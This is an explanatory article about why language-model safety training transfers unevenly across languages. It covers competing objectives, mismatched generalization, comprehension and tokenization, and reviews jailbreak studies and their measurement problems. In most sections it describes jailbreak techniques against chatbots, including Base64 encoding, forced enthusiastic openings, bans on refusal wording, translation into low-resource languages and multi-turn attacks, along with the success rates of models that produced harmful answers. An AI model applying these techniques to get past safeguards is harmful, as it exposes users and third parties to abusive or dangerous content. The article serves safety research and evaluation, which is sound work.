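# Why safety training fails across languages: competing objectives, mismatched generalization and the other explanations

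## What is safety training, and what counts as a failure in another language?

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, but its effects carry over unevenly between languages. A chatbot will often refuse a harmful request in English and carry out the same request in Bengali or Swahili, and researchers disagree about why. One possible explanation is mismatched generalization, in which safety training doesn't extend to a language the model learned earlier. Another is competing objectives, in which the model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. The model may also understand the language less well, or its software may split the text into too many pieces. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how developers train a model, in what order and on which languages.

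### From predicting text to refusing requests

Llama 2 is a good example because Meta published the sizes of its main training sets and a table of its pretraining languages. The model was released in 2023 and is far behind current models.

A model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report doing this over 2 trillion tokens of public online text. Nobody labels the text as good or bad. The Meta team chose to leave toxic pages in, partly because it expected safety training to need fewer examples that way, and it warned against deploying the pretrained model without a good deal of safety training. The pretrained model continues text in any language it has seen enough of, with no particular tendency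 to decline anything.

Instruction tuning turns that program into an assistant. Annotators write prompts and good answers to them, and the model learns to predict the answers. Meta stopped at 27,540 of these pairs after finding that a small, clean set worked better than the millions of third-party examples it had set aside. Some of the pairs teach refusal. In one published example, a user asks for a brutal "roast" full of swearing, and the annotator's answer declines and suggests constructive feedback instead.

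Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An annotator writes a prompt, reads two answers from different versions of the model and picks the better one. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million such comparisons, some about helpfulness and some about safety, and used them to train reward models, which score answers as people would. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the basic training loss is

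$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead of the rejected one. Meta built separate reward models for helpfulness and for safety, since the two aims sometimes conflict, and let the safety score decide whenever a prompt carried a risk tag or the safety score fell below 0.15.

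The language model then trains against those scores. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{D},\, g \sim \pi}\Big[R(g \mid p) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(g \mid p)\,\|\,\pi_0(g \mid p)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, $p$ is a prompt from it, and $g$ is the answer that the current model $\pi$ generates. The first term, $R$, is the reward model's score, so raising its average makes well-scored answers more likely. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized (Meta used 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones). Without the penalty, a model can end up producing odd text that the reward model overrates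 and people dislike.

The formula averages over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, which matters a lot for languages other than English. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains no Swahili prompts, training never scores an answer to a Swahili prompt, and the model's behaviour in Swahili changes only as a side effect of the changes made for English. The size of that side effect is an empirical question, and much of the dispute is about it.

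### How much of each language goes in

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to a mismatch between pretraining, which gives a model its languages, and safety training, which has mostly been in English and does not regulate the model's behavior in all of them. The published numbers make this explanation plausible.

Llama 2's language table lists the pretraining data as 89.70% English and 0.07% Ukrainian, according to *MEXA* (2024), a paper on testing models in many languages. If Ukrainian pages are of ordinary length, 0.07% of the 2 trillion tokens is about 1.4 billion. Meta's 1.4 million preference comparisons average about 1,030 tokens each, counting both answers, for a total of roughly 1.5 billion. The pretraining data therefore contains about as much Ukrainian as Meta has preference data in all languages combined.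 Newer models also have far more pretraining data than post-training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open Olmo 3 family used 5.93 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage and 45 billion in post-training, which includes instruction tuning and the stages after it. That is a ratio of about 130 to 1, and safety is only one part of post-training.

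Most models have no published breakdown of their pretraining data by language. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and running a language identifier over the output. On Llama 2, where they could check the estimates, the method put languages in roughly the right order (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes). A rank correlation is weak evidence about the exact size of a very small share, so the small numbers below are rough. Common Crawl, in the first row, is a public archive of web pages and a main source of pretraining text.

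| Percentage of text | English | Chinese | German | Japanese | Outside the ten largest web languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (sampled) | 43.0 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| Llama 2 (published) | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.1, mostly unidentified text such as code |
| Llama 3.1 (estimated) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 (estimated) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 (estimated) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

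Telugu and Swahili are both in the last column, whose languages together make up about 1% of the text for Qwen 3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yet the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model solved 84.0% of a set of school maths problems in Telugu and 74.4% in Swahili, against 95.6% in English. These scores show that the model can follow questions in both languages, but not that it writes good Swahili.

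The amount of training text in a language can't be the whole reason for scores like these, because much of what a model learns in English seems to work in other languages too. When Takase and Honda compared models on Japanese tests, scores on translated maths and exam questions rose with the total amount of training, whatever its language, while knowledge of Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese. The trend lines explained only about 60% of the variation, and the comparison covered a single language. Still, it suggests that a model can become quite capable in a language without training on much text in it. It doesn't show whether refusal transfers between languages as well as arithmetic does.

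Much less information is available about the languages of the safety data itself. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta never disclosed them for Llama 2, and Touvron and colleagues say that their testing was only in English. For Llama 3, *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), a study of what models know about different countries, reports that 8% of the pretraining data was multilingual. It also lists the eight languages in which Meta tuned the model for safety (English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai), but not the amount of data in each.

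Most developers publish neither kind of figure. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the pretraining documentation of 41 openly available models or groups of models, and only two met its strict standard for language make-up, which requires the share of every language above 1% and the method of identifying languages. Llama 3.1 missed the standard despite giving an overall multilingual share. The 14 most open projects also missed it, although outsiders can obtain their training data and count for themselves. Outsiders can't do this for closed models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, closed and open, and found that training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Researchers use substitute figures instead. *All Languages Matter* (2023), a study of safety in ten languages, uses the figures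 for the older GPT-3 (92.65% English, under 0.01% Bengali) as a reference point for ChatGPT, whose own figures are not public.

### How little safety research looks beyond English

Safety research, like the data, leans toward English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers from computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". They excluded the 28% that weren't about language model safety and recorded which languages the rest studied. In 2024, 118 papers covered only English and 35 covered other languages, up from 6 and 1 in 2020.

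The survey describes this as a widening gap, which is true of the number of papers, but the share of papers that cover languages other than English held steady at a little under a quarter in both 2023 and 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers did not state which language they studied.

The survey excludes machine-learning conferences, where Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. So it probably undercounts multilingual work, though it undercounts English work too.

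Yong and colleagues also found that, of 24 top-ranked models with a published report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output. Some of the other developers may have done this work without reporting it.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has plenty of text available for training, and a low-resource language has little, regardless of how many people speak it. Deng and colleagues classify a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. Bengali is low-resource by this rule, although it has some 285 million native speakers.

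Shen and colleagues take their categories, which have no middle tier, from No Language Left Behind, a Meta translation project. Their low-resource group ranges from Urdu to Kamba, a language of Kenya, while the low-resource languages in Deng and colleagues' main experiments are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Averages for "low-resource languages" are therefore not directly comparable between papers.

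Neither rule describes the training data of any particular model. Under the Common Crawl thresholds, English is the only high-resource language in Llama 2's pretraining data. German makes up over 6% of the web sample but only 0.17% of Llama 2's data, which puts it in the middle tier. A study that classifies German as high-resource based on its share of the web may therefore misclassify it for the model it tests.

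### One request, four outcomes

Take the request for an obscene roast, and suppose that a user sends it in Swahili to a model that declines it in English.

Two outcomes are easy to label. The model may also decline in Swahili, which is a refusal and the result its developers wanted. Or it may write the roast, including the swearing. This is harmful compliance, meaning an on-topic answer that helps with the request.

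But the model may also produce something useless. It might repeat the question, trail off into broken sentences, or take "roast" literally and explain how to cook a chicken. Or it might deflect by saying it doesn't handle Swahili well and asking the user to switch to English.

A test that counts only harmful answers will record an off-topic answer or a deflection as a success, because neither contains the abusive roast the user asked for. But neither reply is evidence that the model identified the request as one to decline. If the developer improves the model's Swahili and changes nothing else, the model may well write the roast.

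How much this distorts a result depends on the arithmetic. Deng and colleagues sort answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, and report unsafe answers as a share of all answers, so every invalid answer pulls the rate down. Shen and colleagues use the labels harmful, harmless and irrelevant and leave the irrelevant answers out:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}$$

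They report irrelevant answers separately, through a "following rate", the share of all answers that are relevant. For GPT-4 in Hausa, the following rate was 76% and the harmful rate was 32%. Counted over all answers, the harmful rate would be about 24%.

Neither scheme has a label for deflections, such as a request for English. Deng and colleagues count an answer as safe if it declines an unsafe question, and a request for English could easily pass as declining. Shen and colleagues reserve "harmless" for answers that recognise the malicious intent, so the same request should count as irrelevant. In the main experiments of both studies, GPT-4 labelled the answers after software had translated them back into English. Deng and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against those of human raters and found close agreement (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). But the raters also read translations,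 so the check can't show whether translation made an answer clearer or more garbled than the original.

Testing a model on harmless requests can reveal the false successes. If a model deflects a request for a birthday greeting in Swahili as readily as a request for abuse, its deflections have nothing to do with harm. Selectivity measures this as the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. If deflections count as refusals, a model that turns away nearly every request in Swahili has a selectivity close to zero, even though its rate of harmful answers is very low.

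## What do the competing explanations say, and what does each predict?

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt introduced competing objectives and mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts reworked to get an answer that a model would normally refuse. They tested three chatbots from spring 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

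### Conflicting aims and missing coverage

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives compete when a prompt forces the model to choose between refusing and doing what the rest of its training rewards. One attack tells the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic sentence. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal would then be a very odd continuation. Another attack forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

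Wei and colleagues checked this by changing one part of each attack. They used 32 harmful prompts, taken or adapted from the two companies' own safety tests. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of them with no attack, to 22% with the enthusiastic opening, and to 6% when a plain greeting replaced it. The rules against refusing raised the figure to 25%, while reversed rules that encouraged apologies and caveats brought it to zero. So the content of the instruction matters, not just its presence. The numbers are small, though, since 22% of 32 prompts is only seven, and the enthusiastic opening never worked on Claude v1.3.

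Mismatched generalization occurs when a model learns abilities in pretraining that its safety training doesn't cover, because pretraining uses much more varied text. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, probably because it had seen a lot of it in pretraining. When the prompts were in Base64 and asked for an encoded answer, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them.

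The ablation is less convincing here. Encoding only the request got three harmful answers out of 32 from GPT-4, and asking only for an encoded answer got two, while the combination got eleven. Wei and colleagues conclude that the encoded request matters more, but the same two tests on Claude v1.3 got zero and one, which, if anything, suggests the opposite. The combination also includes an instruction about the form of the answer, whose effect they compare to that of the enthusiastic opening. So even the textbook example of mismatched generalization may involve some competition between objectives. The cleanest evidence for mismatched generalization comes from sending the encoded request with no instructions, which got five harmful answers from GPT-4, against one for the same prompts in plain English.

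The paper lists translation as a way to disguise a prompt, under mismatched generalization. The same reasoning applies to a language such as Zulu if pretraining included some Zulu text and safety training included none. None of the 30 methods tested was a plain translation, so the paper offers this only as a hypothesis. Base64 isn't a close stand-in for a human language, because ordinary Zulu text presumably includes people discussing crime and disapproving of it, which might help refusal carry over.

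Wei and colleagues also argue that making models bigger won't fix either problem by itself. Competing objectives would remain at any size because they come from what training rewards. The RLHF objective penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, which leaves some trade-off between safety and earlier training. Mismatched generalization could even get worse, because a bigger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand requests in Base64, while the more capable GPT-4 could and sometimes complied with them. They conclude that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

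This argument is only about scale. A developer might extend safety training as fast as the model's abilities grow, and a bigger model might also carry refusal from one language to another more reliably. One comparison on Base64 can't rule out either possibility.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for both hypotheses was indirect, because the models were closed. They couldn't check whether the safety data contained Base64, or look inside a model for signs that it had detected harm. Instead, they designed attacks based on each hypothesis and tested whether they worked. A working attack fits the hypothesis behind it but may also fit others, and for translated requests there are at least two more possible explanations.

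### Weaker comprehension and split words

A model may understand the language less well, and it can't refuse a request as harmful if it doesn't understand what the request is. Mismatched generalization, by contrast, assumes that the model does understand the request.

Poor comprehension can also make a model look safe. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "safety-by-failure". It covers models that read images as well as text, including PALO and PARROT, which became multilingual late in training. In low-resource languages, these two gave fewer unsafe answers but also refused less often, because they had not understood the harmful instructions.

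A bad translation has much the same effect, even when the model handles the language well. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rate 945 MultiJail translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The raters judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. One severe mistranslation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car, so a model that answers it hasn't failed at safety.

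The other candidate is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Tokenizers typically build their vocabulary from letter sequences that are frequent in a body of training text. Common English words usually get a token each, while words in a rarer language end up in several pieces. The usual measure of this is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

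$$F_{m,l} = \mathbb{E}_{w \in W_l}\big[\,|T_m(w)|\,\big]$$

Here $T_m(w)$ is the list of tokens that model $m$'s tokenizer makes from the word $w$, and the average runs over the words of a text $W_l$ in language $l$. A fertility of 1 means one token per word.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, suggest that this could weaken safety because a model may only loosely connect a word for something dangerous with its meaning when the word is split into many fragments, making refusal training less effective. Their experiments test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, so extending the explanation to refusal is a hypothesis by analogy. Their formula also treats any text between two spaces as one word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the languages in their lowest tier, don't normally put spaces between words, so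 the formula will overstate their fertility unless someone splits the text into words first.

### A toy model of refusal

A small formula makes the differences between these explanations exact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(g \cdot h - c - b)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the one from the reward model's loss. The other terms are:

- $h$, how strongly the model recognises harm in the request;
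- $g$, how strongly that recognition drives refusal in the language of the request;
- $c$, the pull of instructions towards answering;
- $b$, a constant that stops the model from refusing everything.

Suppose in English $h = 5$, $g = 1$, $c = 0$ and $b = 2$. The sum inside the brackets is 3, and $\sigma(3)$ is about 0.95, so the model refuses 95% of harmful requests. Now suppose it refuses only 50% in another language, which means the sum has fallen to zero. That happens if $g$ drops to 0.4, $h$ drops to 2, or $c$ rises to 3, and nobody could tell which from the refusal rate alone.

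Harmless requests give part of the answer because $h$ is 0 for them, so $g \cdot h$ is 0 and refusal depends only on $c$ and $b$.

| Setting ($b = 2$ throughout) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: $g = 1$, $h = 5$, $c = 0$ | 95% | 12% | 83 points |
| Recognition drives refusal less: $g = 0.4$ | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| The model recognises less harm: $h = 2$ | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
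| Instructions pull harder: $c = 3$ | 50% | 0.7% | 49 points |
| Two smaller changes: $g = 0.7$, $c = 1.5$ | 50% | 3% | 47 points |

Selectivity falls in every case, so a drop in selectivity doesn't identify the cause either. The two refusal rates have to be read separately.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula of a similar form to real data, 1.9 million responses to MultiJail prompts from 61 configurations of closed models:

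$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The term $\theta_j$ is the general safety of model $j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for language $L$. The difficulty of prompt $i$ is $\beta_i$. The term $\gamma_L$ adds the general difficulty of the language, and $\tau_{iL}$ adds any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The multiplier $\alpha_i$ reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

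These terms locate a failure in a model, a language, a prompt or some combination of them, but they don't identify its mechanism. If a model does badly in Swahili across all prompts, $\delta_{jL}$ will be negative whether the model recognises less harm in Swahili, acts less on the harm it recognises, or follows instructions more readily. Zhang and colleagues checked translation quality and comprehension separately for a similar reason, and they warn against attributing the gap between languages to a single cause.

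### Measurements that separate the causes

#### Harmless requests

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected data that allow a rough version of the test with harmless requests. They gave models a request and a link, and recorded whether the model fetched the page. Declining to fetch is a reasonable stand-in for refusing. Averaged over four closed models, the share of harmful requests declined this way was 61% in English and 27% in Igbo. For harmless requests to summarise a page, the share was between 4% and 5% in both languages.

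If a stronger pull towards answering had caused the drop in refusals of harmful requests, the toy formula would put the refusal rate for harmless requests in Igbo at about 1%. The actual rate barely moved, which fits a fall in $g$ or $h$ much better. This is a rough calculation on averages, and the four models behaved very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 79% to 23%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 60% to 52%.

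The test can't separate $c$ from $b$, because they enter the formula in the same way. A language in which a model is less inclined to refuse anything would give the same result as one in which instructions pull harder. And $b$ may well differ between languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They used harmless requests that look risky, and counted how often a judge model found the altered version more helpful. Safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the non-English languages they tested than in English.

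On the test set closest to the boundary, refusals explained most of that loss. On the other two sets they explained little of it, and the loss came mainly from less informative answers, which the toy formula leaves out. So a difference in helpfulness between languages is a good reason not to assume that $b$ is constant, though it doesn't measure $b$ directly. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the language fixed and changing only the instruction, so that any change in refusal has to come from $c$.

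The table's 12% refusal rate for harmless requests is also high, which makes a drop easier to detect. If a model refuses only 2% of ordinary harmless requests, a stronger pull of instructions might cut that to 0.1%, and detecting the change would take hundreds of prompts. Harmless requests that look risky, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, are more useful. If such a request has an $h$ of 1, the model initially refuses it 27% of the time. That rate falls to 17% if $g$ drops to 0.4, and to 2% if $c$ rises to 3.

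#### The answers themselves

If a model stops refusing because it no longer understands the request, its answers should get worse too. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results in *Jailbroken* are an extreme example. It refused 97% of the harmful prompts in plain English and only 6% in Base64, yet it gave harmful answers 3% of the time in both cases. The other 91% of its Base64 answers were neither refusals nor on-topic answers. GPT-4's refusals fell much less, from 94% to 66%, but its harmful answers rose from 3% to 34%. Comparing refusal rates alone would therefore make GPT-3.5 Turbo look like the more dangerous model.

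Wei and colleagues also asked each model one harmless question under every attack, to check that it could still answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't answer it in Base64. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, but it also refused the harmless question under those attacks, so its perfect score there is little evidence that it had recognised harm.

Partial comprehension is harder to detect. A model might know enough Igbo to write a usable answer but miss the slang or phrasing that made the request harmful. Its answers would look fine even though $h$ was low. So fluent answers are only weak evidence against poor comprehension, even though garbled answers are good evidence of it.

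Judging the answers also adds error. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic judges with people on 185 responses. Both judges agreed with the people more often on whether a response was a refusal than on whether it was unsafe. The paper therefore reports refusal and unsafe compliance as separate outcomes.

#### Comprehension probes and internal measurements

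Low $g$ produces the same refusal rates as low $h$ on both harmful and harmless requests, and the answers can be equally fluent. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) makes the same point about real models: a model that fails to recognise harm looks the same from the outside as one that recognises it and answers anyway.

One way to separate them is to test the model's comprehension directly. Nawal and colleagues use a probe in which the model summarises the goal of a request in English and labels its intent, without carrying it out. If a model correctly describes a request in Swahili as an attempt to do harm, but helps with the same request in another conversation, the failure can't be due to poor Swahili. This doesn't quite prove that $h$ was high when it answered, because a model that can identify harm when asked about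 it may not do so while writing an answer. Nawal and colleagues treat the link between their probe and the models' answers as a correlation.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure this more directly. They record the model's internal activity on many harmful and harmless prompts, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get a harmfulness direction. The further a new prompt's activity lies along this direction, the higher its harm score. If harmful Swahili prompts score well above harmless ones, the model has some information about harm in Swahili, whether or not it uses that information.

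This only helps if recognising harm and refusing are separate inside the model, and there is evidence that they are. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined internal activity at the end of the user's request and at the formatting markers that follow it. Prompts clustered by whether they were harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the markers. Removing only the markers cut refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a model tested in English and several Indian languages, where the internal change that accompanies refusal was nearly at right angles to the direction representing harm in every layer.

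*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) uses this to classify failures. A failure is "upstream" if the model's internal representation of harm is too weak to trigger refusal (low $h$ in the toy formula), "downstream" if the model represents the harm but doesn't refuse (low $g$), and "mixed" if both problems contribute ($h$ and $g$ both somewhat low).

The sorting can be ambiguous because a harm score has no natural unit. Suppose that harmful prompts score lower in Swahili than in English, but still well above harmless Swahili prompts. One researcher might call this weaker recognition because the score is lower, while another might call it intact recognition with a weaker effect on refusal because harmful and harmless prompts remain easy to tell apart. Both interpretations fit the formula, since refusal depends only on the product $g \cdot h$. It helps to check which one a paper uses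 before accepting its conclusion.

### The predictions side by side

The table takes each explanation in its pure form, with everything else unchanged.

| Explanation | Refusal of harmless requests | Answers to harmful requests | Comprehension probe | Internal harm score | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization ($g$ falls) | No change | Usable and harmful | Passes | Still separates harmful from harmless | Safety training in the language |
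| Competing objectives ($c$ rises) | Falls | Usable and harmful | Passes | Still separates them | Removing the competing instruction |
| Weaker comprehension ($h$ falls) | No change, unless deflections count as refusals | Often off-topic or garbled | Fails | Separates them poorly | More general training in the language |
| Token fragmentation ($h$ or $g$ falls) | No change | Worse if splitting harms comprehension | Could go either way | Weaker as words split into more pieces | The same text in fewer tokens |

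The first row is a simplification. A model might fully understand a Swahili request and still not treat it as harmful, because it learned what counts as harmful from English examples. This fits the definition of mismatched generalization, since safety training didn't extend to Swahili, but the harm score would be low. Distinguishing this model from one that can't read the request requires a comprehension probe as well as an internal measurement.

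Token fragmentation, the splitting of words into many pieces, may not be a separate cause. It could lead to safety failures by making a language harder for the model to understand. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that higher fertility (more tokens per word) went with lower accuracy on exam questions in all 50 of its comparisons, across ten models and five subjects. But it also notes that languages with little training text tend to have high fertility, so the shortage of text may explain some of the lower accuracy.

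The same problem affects any comparison between languages. A language with little text on the web probably has little pretraining data, little safety data and a poor fit with the tokenizer. Mismatched generalization, weaker comprehension and token fragmentation all predict that models will refuse harmful requests least reliably in such languages, so finding this pattern doesn't favour any one of them. Experiments that change one of these factors at a time are much more informative.

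The competing objectives explanation has a different problem: it doesn't obviously predict a gap between languages. The same instruction should push the model to comply about as strongly in Swahili as in English. It could override refusal in Swahili but not in English if instruction-following training carried over to Swahili better than refusal training, and then the explanation already includes some mismatched generalization.

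One failure can also have several causes, as in the row of the toy table where two modest changes bring refusal down to 50%, so evidence for one cause is not evidence against the others. Their effects in percentage points also don't simply add up. An instruction with a pull of $c = 1$ lowers refusal from 95% to 88% where $g$ is 1, but from 50% to 27% where $g$ is 0.4, even though the formula includes no interaction between language and instructions.

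## How large is the gap between languages, and does it always run the same way?

In 2023, translating a harmful request into Zulu was enough to get a harmful answer from GPT-4 about half the time. Several newer tests find much smaller gaps, and in some models English is the least safe language. The size and even the direction of a gap depend a good deal on which model a study tests, how it counts unclear answers and how well it translates the prompts.

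### The 79% figure

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from the public test set AdvBench into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its replies back into English, and had people label each reply as a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear. The table covers English, the four languages they classed as low-resource, and Bengali, which they classed as mid-resource. The last column is calculated from the others.

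| Language of the request | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unclear | Harmful answers, with unclear ones left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |

The paper's headline figure of 79% counts a request as successful if GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages, so it measures what an attacker can do with four tries. It is higher than the rate for any single language, and the average for one try is 35%. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, four tries would work 84% of the time, which is close to the observed 79%. The fair comparison is with four tries in other languages, which succeeded 22% of the time for the mid-resource group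 and 11% for the high-resource group. That gap is still large, but smaller than 79% against 1%.

Later papers often repeat the headline figure without this detail. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, quotes a 79% success rate for translating prompts into low-resource languages, and a reader could easily mistake that for the chance that a single translated request succeeds.

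The treatment of unclear answers, which are neither refusals nor harmful, matters even more. Zulu has a much higher rate of harmful answers than Hmong when all answers are counted, but when the unclear ones are left out, Hmong has the higher rate, at 86% against 76%. GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, but two thirds of its replies to them were unclear. In the low-resource languages, it sometimes just identified the language and translated the request into English. It also repeated phrases, explained what a computer virus is instead of helping to release one, and took "script" to mean the script of a play.

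The rate over all answers is the better guide to how much harm a single request can do. The rate without unclear answers comes closer to measuring whether the model still refuses requests it understands, but it has a selection problem, because the requests GPT-4 managed to process in Hmong may have been unusually easy.

Yong and colleagues attribute the failure to mismatched generalization because many of the answers were coherent and on topic. They acknowledge that they show how the attack works but don't explain why. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how GPT-4 had learned Zulu, and Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether bad translations or weak language skills caused the unclear replies. Scots Gaelic is probably their best evidence for mismatched generalization, since only 12% of the replies were unclear and GPT-4 still gave harmful answers to 43% of the requests. The Hmong results are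 at least as consistent with weak comprehension as with mismatched generalization.

Yong and colleagues also tested Base64, which had worked much better for Wei and colleagues, and got one harmful answer in 520. They suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against it in the meantime. If so, developers can close this kind of gap fairly quickly once they know about it.

### Newer tests and what they count

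Translating harmful requests into Zulu no longer seems to work as well on commercial chatbots. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in Zulu, Xhosa, Swahili and Afrikaans, and found single translated requests ineffective. Conversations of several turns did get harmful answers, but they also did in English, at rates from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Using several turns therefore accounted for much of their success.

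Results for open models vary a lot. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 75 prompts and found no unsafe answers in English but 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. These five languages differ by at most three unsafe answers, so their order means little. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 92% in Tajik.

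*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares eight open models on the same attacks. The attacks succeeded against a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model 1.1% of the time in Chinese and 26.8% in Belarusian, but never succeeded against a Qwen model of similar size in either language. They almost never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in any language. But that model also refused a large share of harmless requests in every language, so it is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than its safety score suggests.

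Some of the variation comes from the scoring. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three automatic scorers to the same 150 answers to requests in low-resource languages. The first counted 144 successes (96.0%), the second 94 (62.7%) and the third 4 (2.7%). Translation ranked as the strongest of eight attacks under the first two scorers and as the weakest under the third. A check of 50 final responses from Vicuna, an older open model, explains much of this difference, because 31 of them only translated the request back into English. A scorer that looks for refusals will count such a reply as a success because it contains none, although the user learns nothing from it. GPT-4 also gave such replies in 2023, but human raters classed them as unclear.

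A compliance rate such as the 92% for Tajik is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were usable. *TukaBench* (2026), a test set for African languages, addresses this by labeling deflections separately from refusals and successful attacks.

Translation can also spoil the prompts. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) checked a machine-translated test collection that had already passed automatic validation and found that 1.2% of the items were still in English. English prompts left in a Thai test will make the model's behaviour in Thai look slightly more like its behaviour in English than it is. A garbled translation can make the model look less safe if it hides the harm in a request, or safer if it makes the request impossible to answer.

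### Ten models in 79 languages

By number of languages, the broadest of these tests is that of Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, which covers ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It looks only at requests that a model handled safely in English, and reports how many became unsafe after translation:

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{\text{safe in English and unsafe in translation}}{\text{safe in English}}$$

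The averages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The other requests are left out so that failures that already occur in English aren't blamed on translation.

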